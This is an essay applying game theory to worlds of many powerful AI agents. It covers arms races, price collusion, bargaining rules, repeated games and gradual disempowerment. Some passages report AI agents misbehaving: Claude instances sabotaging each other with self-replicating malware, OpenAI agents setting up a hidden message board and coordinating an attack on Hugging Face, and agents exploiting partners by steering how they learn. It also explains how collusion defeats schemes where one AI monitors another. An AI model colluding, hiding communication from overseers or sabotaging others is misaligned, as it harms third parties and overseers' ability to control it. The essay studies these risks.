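# Game theory for a world of many powerful AI systems: collusion, deception and outcomes that benefit everyone

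## Many powerful AI systems as players in a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. Economists use it to analyse price competition between firms, and strategists use it to analyse arms races between states. AI researchers have taken it up because firms and governments are starting to hand such decisions to software. Much of their work concerns multipolar scenarios, which are futures where many powerful AI systems, serving different principals or goals, act at once and none controls the rest. A principal is the person, firm, state or other body an agent acts for. In most recent experiments the agents are LLM agents, which are large language models set up to choose actions, often with memory and tools, rather than only to answer questions.

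Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a small market of this kind, run for a week among employees in the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025 Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed employees about what they might sell or buy. Claude agents with $100 each to spend then posted offers and haggled on the employees' behalf. They closed 186 deals over real goods, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Now suppose that two large retailers each give an agent control of their prices. Each agent seeks profit for its own retailer, and that profit depends on the prices both agents set. Shoppers want the agents to undercut each other, which the retailers would rather avoid.

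For a higher-stakes case, suppose two rival states each send an agent to negotiate a limit on missiles along a shared border. This is still hypothetical, but not far from reality. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that companies have built language-model tools for military planning, and they expect that later systems might advise or negotiate in military decisions. They also describe simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which AI agents ran eight nation-states. All five models tested escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions. Those models are at least two years old and no real state was involved, so the result is a reason to examine such uses more closely, but it doesn't predict how current systems would behave.

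### Why loyal agents can still clash

Most research on AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its principal wants. Even if this research succeeds completely and each retailer's agent pursues exactly what its retailer wants, the retailers will still be rivals, and the states will still distrust each other. As Hammond and colleagues point out, aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge.

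Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test that comes close to isolating this. Anthropic started three instances of the same Claude model and told each to migrate one shared Python program to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) reports that the agents tried to shut one another down and sometimes resorted to sabotage with self-replicating malware. The malware is arguably an alignment failure as well, since hardly anybody who asks for a code migration wants that. But the clash began before the malware, because the three obedient agents had orders that they could not all carry out.

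### The parts of a game

In game theory, a game has four parts. The players are whoever makes choices, here the agents. The actions are what each player can do, such as set a high or a low price, or deploy missiles or hold back. The payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player, with one number per player for every combination of actions. The information is what each player knows when it chooses, such as whether it has seen the other's move and whether it knows the other's payoffs. A strategy is a full plan that assigns an action to each possible state of the player's knowledge.

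Payoffs need not be monetary or selfish. If a state cares about civilians across the border, its payoffs should reflect that concern. A loyal agent is then one whose payoffs match its principal's.

The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. The table below applies it to the two states. Each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and neither can make a binding promise. Holding back is the cooperative action, and arming is what game theorists call defection. Each cell lists state A's payoff first.

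| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by arming and 2 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 0 by arming and −1 by holding back. Arming is better by 1 point in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. An action is dominated when another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other players choose, so holding back is dominated for A. The same is true for B.

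A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If both states hold back, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by arming. If only one arms, the other can raise its payoff from −1 to 0 by arming too. If both arm, a state that switches alone drops from 0 to −1. Mutual arming is therefore the only equilibrium. Letting states choose at random doesn't add another, because arming always earns a state 1 point more than holding back, so any chance of holding back lowers its expected payoff by that chance times 1 point.

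Both states would still prefer the top-left cell. Moving from 0 each to 2 each is a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one party in a stated set (here, the two states) better off and none worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no further Pareto improvement is possible. Three of the four cells lie on it, including the two lopsided ones, since any move away from 3 and −1 leaves the armed state worse off. Rational play leads to the only cell off the frontier. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all would do better if none did.

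A loyal, intelligent agent would still arm in this derivation, and a more capable one would arm sooner. The choice would change if the principal had a different attitude to the rival, because an aligned agent adopts that attitude, for better or worse. In this table, holding back loses a state 1 point and gives its rival 3, whatever the rival does. A state that valued its rival's points at more than a third of its own would therefore want its agent to hold back, and a loyal agent would do so.

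A more radical objection has particular force for AI. The dominance argument treats B's choice as fixed while A compares its own options. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents may often meet agents very similar to themselves, for instance ones built on the same chatbot. Some decision theorists hold that an agent facing a near-copy should cooperate because the copy will probably choose as it does. With the payoffs above, this reasoning favors cooperation when the agent thinks the chance of a matching choice is above two-thirds. If that chance is p, cooperation yields 3p − 1 on average and defection yields 3 − 3p. The reasoning depends on whether an agent may count its own choice as evidence about the other's choice when it cannot cause that choice. Philosophers have not settled this question, and an agent's designers would have to take a side.

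The same numbers describe the two retailers if "hold back" means keeping the price high and "arm" means undercutting. Each agent gains by undercutting, so both retailers end up with 0 when they could each have had 2. But few people outside the two firms would want the agents to escape this dilemma, because shoppers would pay the higher price. The move from 0 to 2 is a Pareto improvement only if shoppers are not counted among the parties. Anything that helps AI systems cooperate to get two states out of an arms race may also help them keep two sellers' prices high.

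### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. When people want cooperation, the failure is miscoordination if the agents share a single objective and conflict if their objectives overlap only in part. When people want the agents to compete but they cooperate anyway, the failure is collusion. Completely opposed objectives leave no opportunity for cooperation, since one side's gain is the other's loss.

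Agents share an objective if they succeed or fail together, as teammates do, but not if each wants the same prize for itself. Even agents that share an objective can fail, because there may be several good ways to act and they may choose ones that don't fit together. For example, two cars can let an ambulance through by both pulling to the right or both pulling to the left, but not by pulling to different sides. Both solutions are Nash equilibria, neither action is dominated, and the payoffs alone don't favour either side.

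In an experiment on this case from the same report, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 further on the US rule of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and people reviewed them. The two models acted as drivers, choosing their actions from descriptions of each road scene written by a version of GPT-4 that can process images. Models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, leaving no clear path for the emergency vehicle.

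This is an early result with models that are now several generations old, and the design made a clash almost guaranteed, since the experimenters trained the two drivers on opposite rules. The figure of 31 in 40 is therefore not an estimate of anything on real roads. The result is still useful because each model had learned a perfectly good rule, and a test of either one among drivers from its own country would probably have found nothing wrong.

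Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as systems improve. When agents want the same thing and can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, and none has a reason to lie. The problem remains where events move too fast for communication or communication takes too many resources. They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want and greater capability may make things worse.

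Their broad definition of conflict covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a game where interests partly overlap, so it includes an overfished lake as well as a war or a lawsuit. One of their examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which is convenient for one diner but ruinous if everyone's assistant does it. The definition is oddly narrow in one respect, because it excludes the outcome in which one state arms and the other is left at −1. That outcome lies on the frontier, though the weaker state would surely consider it a conflict.

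Collusion is, roughly, cooperation that benefits the agents at the expense of others and defeats the purpose of the setting. The retailers' high prices are the classic case. Collusion also matters for safety, because several schemes for controlling AI depend on one system checking another and fail if the two cooperate. Anderson recounts a case from a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, in which OpenAI agents that were meant to work independently set up a hidden message board and coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. Some agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue.

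Anderson's more general worry is that reducing one of the three failures can make another worse. OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subordinates of a coordinating agent helped make them defer to the group. Training agents to compete instead may teach them to exploit rivals and seek power over them. Agents that hold firmly to their own task are harder for a group to recruit, but they may also be harder to stop and quicker to fight over a shared codebase. Anderson says some of this is conjecture, because OpenAI had switched off monitoring for the evaluations in question and many details were still unpublished when he wrote in August 2026. The tension does not depend on those details, since the two readings of the payoff table already show it.

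### Who set the aim, and who pays for the work

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, has stated the purpose of this research most explicitly. Its *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety* invited projects on safe multipolar scenarios, including game theory, multi-agent simulations and "scenarios avoiding collusion and deception, and pareto-preferred and positive-sum dynamics". Loosely, a pareto-preferred change leaves nobody worse off, and a positive-sum change raises the total benefit. Foresight initially expected to grant $1 million to $1.2 million a year across three areas, including this one. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, open until 31 October 2026, offers typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000 and acknowledges that systems that make cooperation easier can also help collusion and manipulation.

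Larger sums became available in 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* is a joint funding call with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org. It offers up to $1 million per project for work on agents that different actors deploy, with decisions due in autumn 2026. ARIA also runs its own programme, Scaling Trust, which funds tools and theory that let agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's funding at nearly £50 million.

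The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, which seems to belong to the $10 million call, excludes work on classical games such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to agents that use natural language, tools and lasting memory in realistic environments. It also excludes solutions that rely on one overseer controlling every agent, since a multipolar scenario has no such overseer.

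## Pareto-preferred, positive-sum and fair: whose gains count

People who want AI agents to strike good deals tend to describe those deals as pareto-preferred, positive-sum, efficient and fair all at once, but a deal can have one of these properties and lack another. "Pareto-preferred" is another name for a Pareto improvement, so whether a deal qualifies depends on where the players start. Economists call an outcome efficient if it is on the Pareto frontier, which depends only on what other outcomes were possible. A change is positive-sum if it raises the total payoff to a stated set of parties from a stated starting point. A division is fair if it satisfies some principle about who should get how much, and there are several competing principles.

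Suppose two agents can share up to 10 points, and a point is worth the same to both. The table shows four changes, using an equal split as a proxy for fairness.

| Change | Pareto improvement | Ends on the frontier | Positive-sum | Ends in an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (4, 4) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| (0, 0) to (9, 1) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (5, 1) to (1, 9) | no | yes | yes | no |
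| (9, 1) to (5, 5) | no | yes | no | yes |

Every Pareto improvement is positive-sum for the same parties, because the total must rise if somebody gains and nobody loses. But a positive-sum change is not always a Pareto improvement. In the move from (5, 1) to (1, 9), the first agent loses 4 and the second gains 8. The second agent could compensate the first by transferring at least 4 points, but unless it does, the first agent has good reason to resist the move.

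Totals also require the strong assumption that one can compare a point for one party with a point for another. This is easy enough with money, but hard with happiness and harder still between a person and an unfamiliar kind of mind. The Pareto test avoids the problem because each party judges only its own payoff. But it can't rank most changes, since nearly any reform of a large society leaves somebody worse off. *Exploring cooperation the path to utopia* makes this objection, and adds that a group can get stuck even when everyone wants the same change. For example, card players who would all rather switch from hearts to poker may find that no single rule change improves the game.

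### Adding the buyers

The two retailers from the opening example look different once their customers are in the table. Suppose the payoffs are in millions of dollars.

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| High prices | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The move to high prices is a Pareto improvement and positive-sum if we count only the sellers, since each gains 2 and their total rises from 2 to 6. It is neither once we include the buyers, who lose 6, because the total for everyone then falls by 2. The sellers collect 4 of the 6 that the buyers lose, and the other 2 is lost because some people who would have bought at the low price now go without. The sellers could not fully compensate the buyers, because they gained only 4.

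Now suppose the agents have already raised prices, by means that a later section describes. Each seller would lose 2 from a return to competition, so that isn't a Pareto improvement either. An agent that accepted only Pareto improvements for all three parties would keep whichever row was already in place.

The buyers could get around this by paying each seller 2.5 to compete again. Each seller would end up with 3.5 and the buyers with 5, so everyone would do better than at high prices. This deal is voluntary, Pareto-preferred and positive-sum. But it also pays the sellers for having colluded, and it leaves the buyers with half of what they had under competition. We can see what is wrong with it only by asking how the parties got to the starting point of high prices and whether the sellers had any right to it.

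### Choosing a point on the frontier

When two agents divide 10 points, every split that uses all 10 is Pareto-efficient, so the Pareto test doesn't determine which one they should choose. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares several rules for choosing among efficient outcomes. Two of the best known use the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree.

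John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should maximise the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If their payoffs are v₁ and v₂ and their disagreement payoffs are d₁ and d₂, the Nash bargaining solution is the outcome with the largest value of (v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂). When two agents divide 10 and the disagreement point is (0, 0), one receives x and the other receives 10 − x, so the product is x(10 − x). This is largest at x = 5, where it equals 25, while a split of 6 and 4 gives 24.

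If the disagreement point is (2, 0), the product becomes (x − 2)(10 − x), which is largest at x = 6. The first agent now gets 6 and the second gets 4. Each gains 4 compared with no deal, so the first agent keeps its 2-point lead. In general, if the agents' fallback payoffs are d₁ and d₂, the first agent's share is (10 + d₁ − d₂)/2, as long as the deal still benefits both. Its share rises by half a point for each point added to its own fallback or taken from the other's.

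An agent can therefore get more without increasing the total gains. It might find another buyer, which raises its own fallback. It might also threaten the other side. If it could credibly threaten to leave the other side with −2 without making itself worse off, it would again get 6. A later section covers what happens when threats fail.

Suppose that before talks begin, each agent can spend 0.5 to raise its own fallback by 2. If only one does so, it ends with 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 and the other gets 4. If both do so, both fallbacks are 2, they split the 10 equally, and each ends with 4.5. Each agent does better by spending, whether the other doesn't spend (5.5 rather than 5) or does (4.5 rather than 4), so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma before bargaining starts. Two states that build missiles to improve their bargaining position in arms talks face much the same problem.

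In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed another rule, under which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made. If m₁ and m₂ are the highest payoffs the parties could get, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the point on the frontier where (v₁ − d₁)/(v₂ − d₂) equals (m₁ − d₁)/(m₂ − d₂). When two agents divide 10 from a disagreement point of (0, 0), each could get at most 10, so they again get 5 each.

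The two rules give different answers if the second agent can use at most 5 points. The Nash solution is still 5 and 5, because the limit only removes divisions that were not selected before. But the most each agent could get is now 10 for the first and 5 for the second, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the first twice as much as the second, or about 6.67 against 3.33.

Both answers are defensible. Under the Nash rule, a third option never affects which of two options is better, which isn't true of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, unlike the Nash rule, guarantees that an agent never loses from new options that improve what it can get and leave the other agent's highest possible payoff unchanged. The other agent can still lose from them. If the second agent's limit of 5 disappears, its share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule rises from 3.33 to 5 and the first agent's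 falls from 6.67 to 5. Neither rule depends on the units in which each agent measures its payoffs, so neither requires comparing one agent's points with another's.

### When two fair agents fail to agree

Disagreement over fairness can leave both agents with nothing. In a game that Stastny and colleagues use, two agents each choose plan B or plan S without consulting each other. The payoffs are 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and 0 each if they choose differently.

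A utilitarian rule, which maximises the total, favours B because 5 is more than 4. An egalitarian rule, which maximises the smaller payoff, favours S because 2 is more than 1. The Nash rule favours a shared coin toss between the two, if the agents can arrange one. That gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either plan alone. If a utilitarian agent chooses B and an egalitarian agent chooses S, both get 0. Either would have done better by adopting the other's rule.

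Fairness principles rule out some demands. A principle is impartial if it gives the same answer when the parties swap places. If the options were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial principle would support an agent that insisted on the second. If the options were (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial principle would allow a fair coin toss. Fairness is harder to settle in lopsided games that have more than one reasonable answer, and most real negotiations are probably lopsided.

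Stastny and colleagues tested this by pairing small learning agents that had trained separately, as might happen when agents from two companies meet after release. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In two lopsided bargaining games, performance dropped slightly when both agents had learned the same welfare rule and sharply when they had learned different ones. In one of these games, some agents treated a partner's attempt to be fair as cheating and punished it.

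The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable rules and let them switch when a partner seemed to be following a different one. Coordination now failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. But an agent willing to follow either rule ends up following the one its partner prefers if that partner refuses to switch. Each principal therefore has a reason to send an agent that won't switch, and two such agents can end up with nothing.

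The agents in these experiments were far simpler than today's LLM agents. They could not discuss which rule to use, and they knew each other's payoffs exactly. Being able to talk should help, and Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate about principles together. But stubbornness would still be an advantage, since an agent can be just as stubborn in conversation.

### Is voluntary dealing enough for safety?

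Some people hope to avoid these disputes with a weaker requirement, that agents only make deals all sides accept. Then perhaps nobody needs to settle what is fair or what the agents should want. Allison Duettmann's *Gaming the Future* (2024) develops this idea at length. It is a revised version of a book she wrote with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, and it informs Foresight's grants.

Foresight Institute's *Overview* starts from the fact that people want different things and future minds may want even stranger things. We usually agree only to dealings that we expect to benefit us, so voluntary dealings should move a society towards outcomes that are better for everyone by their own standards. The *Overview* calls this only a rule of thumb.

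The powerful also need a reason to keep to voluntary dealings. *Skim the Manual* (Duettmann, 2025) compares voluntary dealing to a river that two armies accept as a border. Neither army thinks the river is ideal, but each expects the other to settle on it, and fighting for a better border would lose each side more than it gained. A player that could sometimes gain by force may still prefer a general norm against force, because weakening it would make it easier for everyone else to use force too. This works only if no player is big enough to ignore the rest, so *Skim the Manual* calls for many centres of power, ready to join forces against any that grows too strong.

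Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* applies this to AI and concludes that in such a world "we need not worry about their goal structure". It argues that an AI system that wants more resources is harmless if it can get them only by offering others something they want. It also argues that aiming for a single dominant AI system with good values is dangerous, because a rival state with nuclear weapons might expect a takeover and strike first, even if the system could never have worked.

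If AI systems become better than people at everything, people may still have something to trade, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or do 20 repairs, while a person can write 1 report or do 2 repairs. For each repair, the system gives up 5 reports, but the person gives up only half a report. If the person does repairs and trades each one to the system for 2 reports, both sides gain.

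The arithmetic shows that there are gains from trade, but not that anyone can live on them. It assumes the system's time is scarce. If a firm can run another copy for less than it costs to feed a person, it can have the copy do the repairs and has no reason to pay the person more than the copy costs.

Voluntary dealing also protects only those whose consent is required. The shoppers in the price example buy voluntarily even at the high price, since they still gain 4 compared with buying nothing. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a reply to the original book, gives the example of waste heat. The heat from one AI system hardly matters, but enough systems could warm the planet until people can't live on it, and it isn't clear whether that would count as an involuntary interaction. Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game* concedes that what counts as voluntary depends on a framework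 of rights that the players have to negotiate. A theory meant to avoid arguments about fairness therefore has to settle one at the start.

*Cooperation with and between AGI's* also questions the comparison with political checks and balances, which depend on limits to politicians' ability to collude. AI systems may cooperate with one another much better than they do with us. They could deal with one another voluntarily and still act like an unchecked government towards people. Miller, Duettmann and Peterson themselves warn that AI agents might cooperate better than people because AI agents can make binding commitments more easily. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* accordingly asks for more than voluntary deals, giving priority to projects that protect vulnerable participants and prevent an unhealthy concentration of influence.

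### Firms that no longer need people

Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is the most detailed challenge to the idea. He imagines software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The most automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and robotics trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages. Regulators can no longer follow what the firms are doing, and it's hard to bring a legal case against companies that make consumers richer. Eventually the firms use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

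Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate and keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one whose result doesn't depend on which agent carries out which step. Competitive pressure to produce causes the outcome in every version, so aligning or shutting down one firm's system would not stop the process.

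Unlike the shoppers who faced high prices, people in this story benefit from the firms' trades at first. But their bargaining position weakens, as the Nash formula roughly illustrates. If firms and people have 10 to divide and each side has a fallback of 0, each gets 5. If automation then raises the total to 100 and the firms' fallback to 90, because they can do nearly everything without people, the firms get 95 and people still get 5. Nobody has used force and people are no poorer, but their share has fallen from a half to a twentieth. If the firms' fallback reaches 100, there is no surplus left to divide and people get 0.

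Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy serves people largely because it depends on them as workers and pays them wages that they then spend. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI replaces that labour, people could lose their influence even while they grow richer, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI activity also bids up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. Both could happen without any AI system seeking power or planning a takeover.

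Critics have replied that the automated firms in Critch's story are misaligned. If a firm's systems served its shareholders, they would pass on the profits and warn the board long before the oxygen ran out. Others answer that boards may knowingly give up oversight to keep pace with rivals, even while each wishes that all the others would stop. But a system that drifts from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking is not very loyal. The critics seem right that loyal systems would prevent the story's ending, at least for shareholders. Loyalty to the owners doesn't protect people who own no shares and have no labour to sell, because they are not the firms' principals.

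Another reply is that competition would take a very long time to squeeze out the more humane owners. Suppose that owners who care only about growth reinvest 99% of their income, while others reinvest 95% and spend the rest on human needs. If both groups earn equal returns, the second group's wealth will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time the first group's has grown 10,000-fold. Firms that care about people therefore need not lose quickly, but this assumes that property stays secure and that people own some of it to begin with.

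Governments could supply what voluntary trade doesn't by taxing the automated economy and sharing the proceeds. The leading powers are few enough to negotiate with one another, and they have an interest in survival. Kulveit and colleagues doubt the sharing would last, because a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. They may underestimate how long people will stay useful, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts like theirs assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But if the bargaining picture is even roughly right, people would do better to secure ownership and political rights early, while employers and governments still lose something by refusing to cooperate with them.

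## Repeated play, contracts and the choice among equilibria

If others can refuse to deal with a party in future, that party has an incentive to treat them well now. Game theorists study this incentive using repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice each round and can respond to what happened earlier.

### When repetition is enough

Suppose the two rival states must decide every month whether to arm, with the same payoffs as before. If both hold back, each gets 2, which game theorists call R (for reward). If both arm, each gets 0, called P (punishment). If only one arms, it gets 3, called T (temptation), and the other gets −1.

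A state's discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the state values the next monthly round relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9, a point next month is worth 0.9 points now, and a point the month after is worth 0.81. The discount factor can also account for the chance that the game ends before the next round.

Now let both states play grim trigger, a strategy of holding back until somebody arms and then arming for ever. A state that sticks to it gets R every month, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). A state that arms gets T this month and P in every later month, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

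R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3. Arming gains 1 point now but loses 2 points in every later month, so even a fairly impatient state prefers to hold back. The threat is credible because neither state gains by holding back alone once it expects the other to arm forever. The retailers' agents face the same threshold when deciding whether to undercut each other.

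This assumes that each state immediately sees what the other did. If a violation takes an extra month to detect, the violator collects 3 points twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least 0.58. Mistakes are a worse problem, since under grim trigger a single false alarm ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which holds back at first and then copies the other side's last move, is more forgiving. But if two states play it and one arms by accident, they take turns arming from then on, and each averages 1 point a month instead of 2.

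The states also must not know which month will be the last. In the last month, neither state can be punished later for arming, so both arm. Restraint in the month before then earns nothing, so both arm in that month too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* discusses this as the Chainstore Paradox. The paradox is a concern for agents that work on one task with a fixed deadline, although a loyal agent should also consider what its principal could lose after the task ends.

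### The folk theorem and its cost

Grim trigger is one of many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough and can see one another's actions, any achievable average payoffs that give each player more than it can guarantee itself result from some equilibrium. Here, each state can guarantee itself at least 0 by always arming. Game theorists all knew the theorem in the 1950s before anyone had published it, which is how it got its name.

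Some of these equilibria are bad for one or both states. Suppose state A arms in every odd month while B holds back, both hold back in even months, and any departure from the pattern leads both to arm for ever. A averages 2.5 and B averages 0.5. B accepts this because it would average 0 if both armed every month, and with a discount factor of about 0.77 or more it never gains by breaking the pattern. Both states arming every month is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

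Repetition makes cooperation possible but not necessarily likely. *Reputation and Repeated Games* concludes that even infinite repetition is not a satisfactory escape from the paradox. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game, equilibrium play puts almost no restriction on what an observer might see. An auditor who reads a year of two agents' logs therefore can't infer from the theory alone whether they are playing rationally, or what they will do next.

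### What selects an equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one the players reach. Thomas Schelling proposed that players can coordinate on focal points, which are solutions that stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. If two people win a prize only by naming the same number from 1 to 100, every number is equally good, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100.

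Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions of this sort that researchers had earlier put to groups of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, a group of strong open models roughly matched people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. Extra reasoning didn't help. One model wrote long justifications and then picked the first option in a list the researchers had shuffled. When asked for the most culturally relevant option, the models matched or beat people, so they seem to have had the knowledge but not used it when told to coordinate.

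Payoffs can also guide the choice among equilibria, but they can favor two different ones. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which one can catch alone. The payoffs below come from *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), reduced to two players.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
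|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 20, 20 | 0, 12 |
| A hunts hare | 12, 0 | 12, 12 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that both players get more there than in the hare equilibrium. But if A thinks B will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag gives A an expected payoff of 20p and hunting hare gives 12 for certain, so stag is better only if p is above 0.6. In a symmetric two-player game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Here that is the hare equilibrium, because hunting hare gives 12 and hunting stag gives an expected 10.

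Hunting the stag is riskier in larger groups. The original version has ten LLM agents, and the hunt fails unless all ten join. If each of the other nine joins independently with the same probability, joining is worthwhile only if that probability exceeds 94%. Firms deciding whether to adopt a costly safety practice that works only if every firm adopts it would be in a similar position.

The repeated arms race has the same structure if each state chooses between grim trigger and always arming. Grim trigger earns 2/(1 − δ) against itself and −1 against a state that always arms. Always arming earns 3 against grim trigger and 0 against itself. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if the other state plays it with probability at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). At the threshold of δ = 1/3, a state would need to be certain that its rival plays grim trigger. The required probability falls to one half at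 δ = 1/2 and one eighth at δ = 0.8. Meeting the 1/3 threshold therefore means that cooperation can last between players who already expect it, but not that a wary player should try it.

### Populations that adapt and agents that learn

These probabilities also predict where a changing population ends up. Replicator dynamics is a model in which each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average, so strategies that earn more than average become more common. Users switching to whichever AI agent performs best would produce the same effect without any reproduction.

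When δ = 0.8, two grim-trigger players earn 10 each over the whole game. If 20% of the population plays grim trigger and the rest always arm, grim trigger earns 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average and always arming earns 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so grim trigger spreads until it takes over. If grim trigger starts at 10%, it earns 0.1 while always arming earns 0.3, and it dies out. The dividing line is again one eighth. The one-shot dilemma has no such line, because arming earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so cooperation disappears from any mixed starting population.

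Small, persistent shocks, such as occasional mistakes, can eventually move a population from one equilibrium to another. Kandori and colleagues showed in 1993 that these shocks favour the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. In the two-player stag hunt, 60% of a population of hare hunters would have to switch by chance before stag hunting caught on, but only 40% of a population of stag hunters would have to switch for hare hunting to take over. The long run may be very long, however. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of LLM agents in stag hunts, notes that such theories do not show that LLM agents form their beliefs as the models assume.

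Replicator dynamics involves no foresight, but a learning agent can take into account that its partner is also learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Half their games were against another learning agent and half were against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, and they had to infer from the play which kind of partner they had. The agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers trained them only against another learner, or told them who the partner was, they ended in mutual defection.

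Playing many strangers taught the agents to adapt to a partner within a single game. This made them open to extortion, where the partner rewards concessions just enough to make conceding worthwhile and keeps the larger share, as state A did in the lopsided arms race. When the researchers then set two extortionate agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

This result is encouraging for agents of equal ability, though it comes from one simple game with small networks. The extortion stage is less encouraging, because an agent that adapts may meet one that has learned to exploit adaptation and doesn't adapt in return. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that some language model agents exploited a partner by steering its learning, and in other games steered it towards an outcome good for both.

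### Changing the game

People rarely rely on repetition alone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with reputation, mediation and contracts. Each mechanism changes the states' dilemma differently.

A reputation system gives players a record of how each potential partner has treated others. Suppose state A meets a new partner every month. If A arms against B in January, B may never meet A again, but C can read the record in February and arm against A. If every partner reads the record and acts on it, cooperation still requires δ ≥ 1/3. If each partner does so only with probability q, cooperation requires δq ≥ 1/3, so if half of them do, δ must be at least 2/3.

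Records also need context. C armed against A to punish it, but a later partner who sees only that C armed might punish C. Adding the histories of past partners solves this in principle, but leaves a much longer record to interpret.

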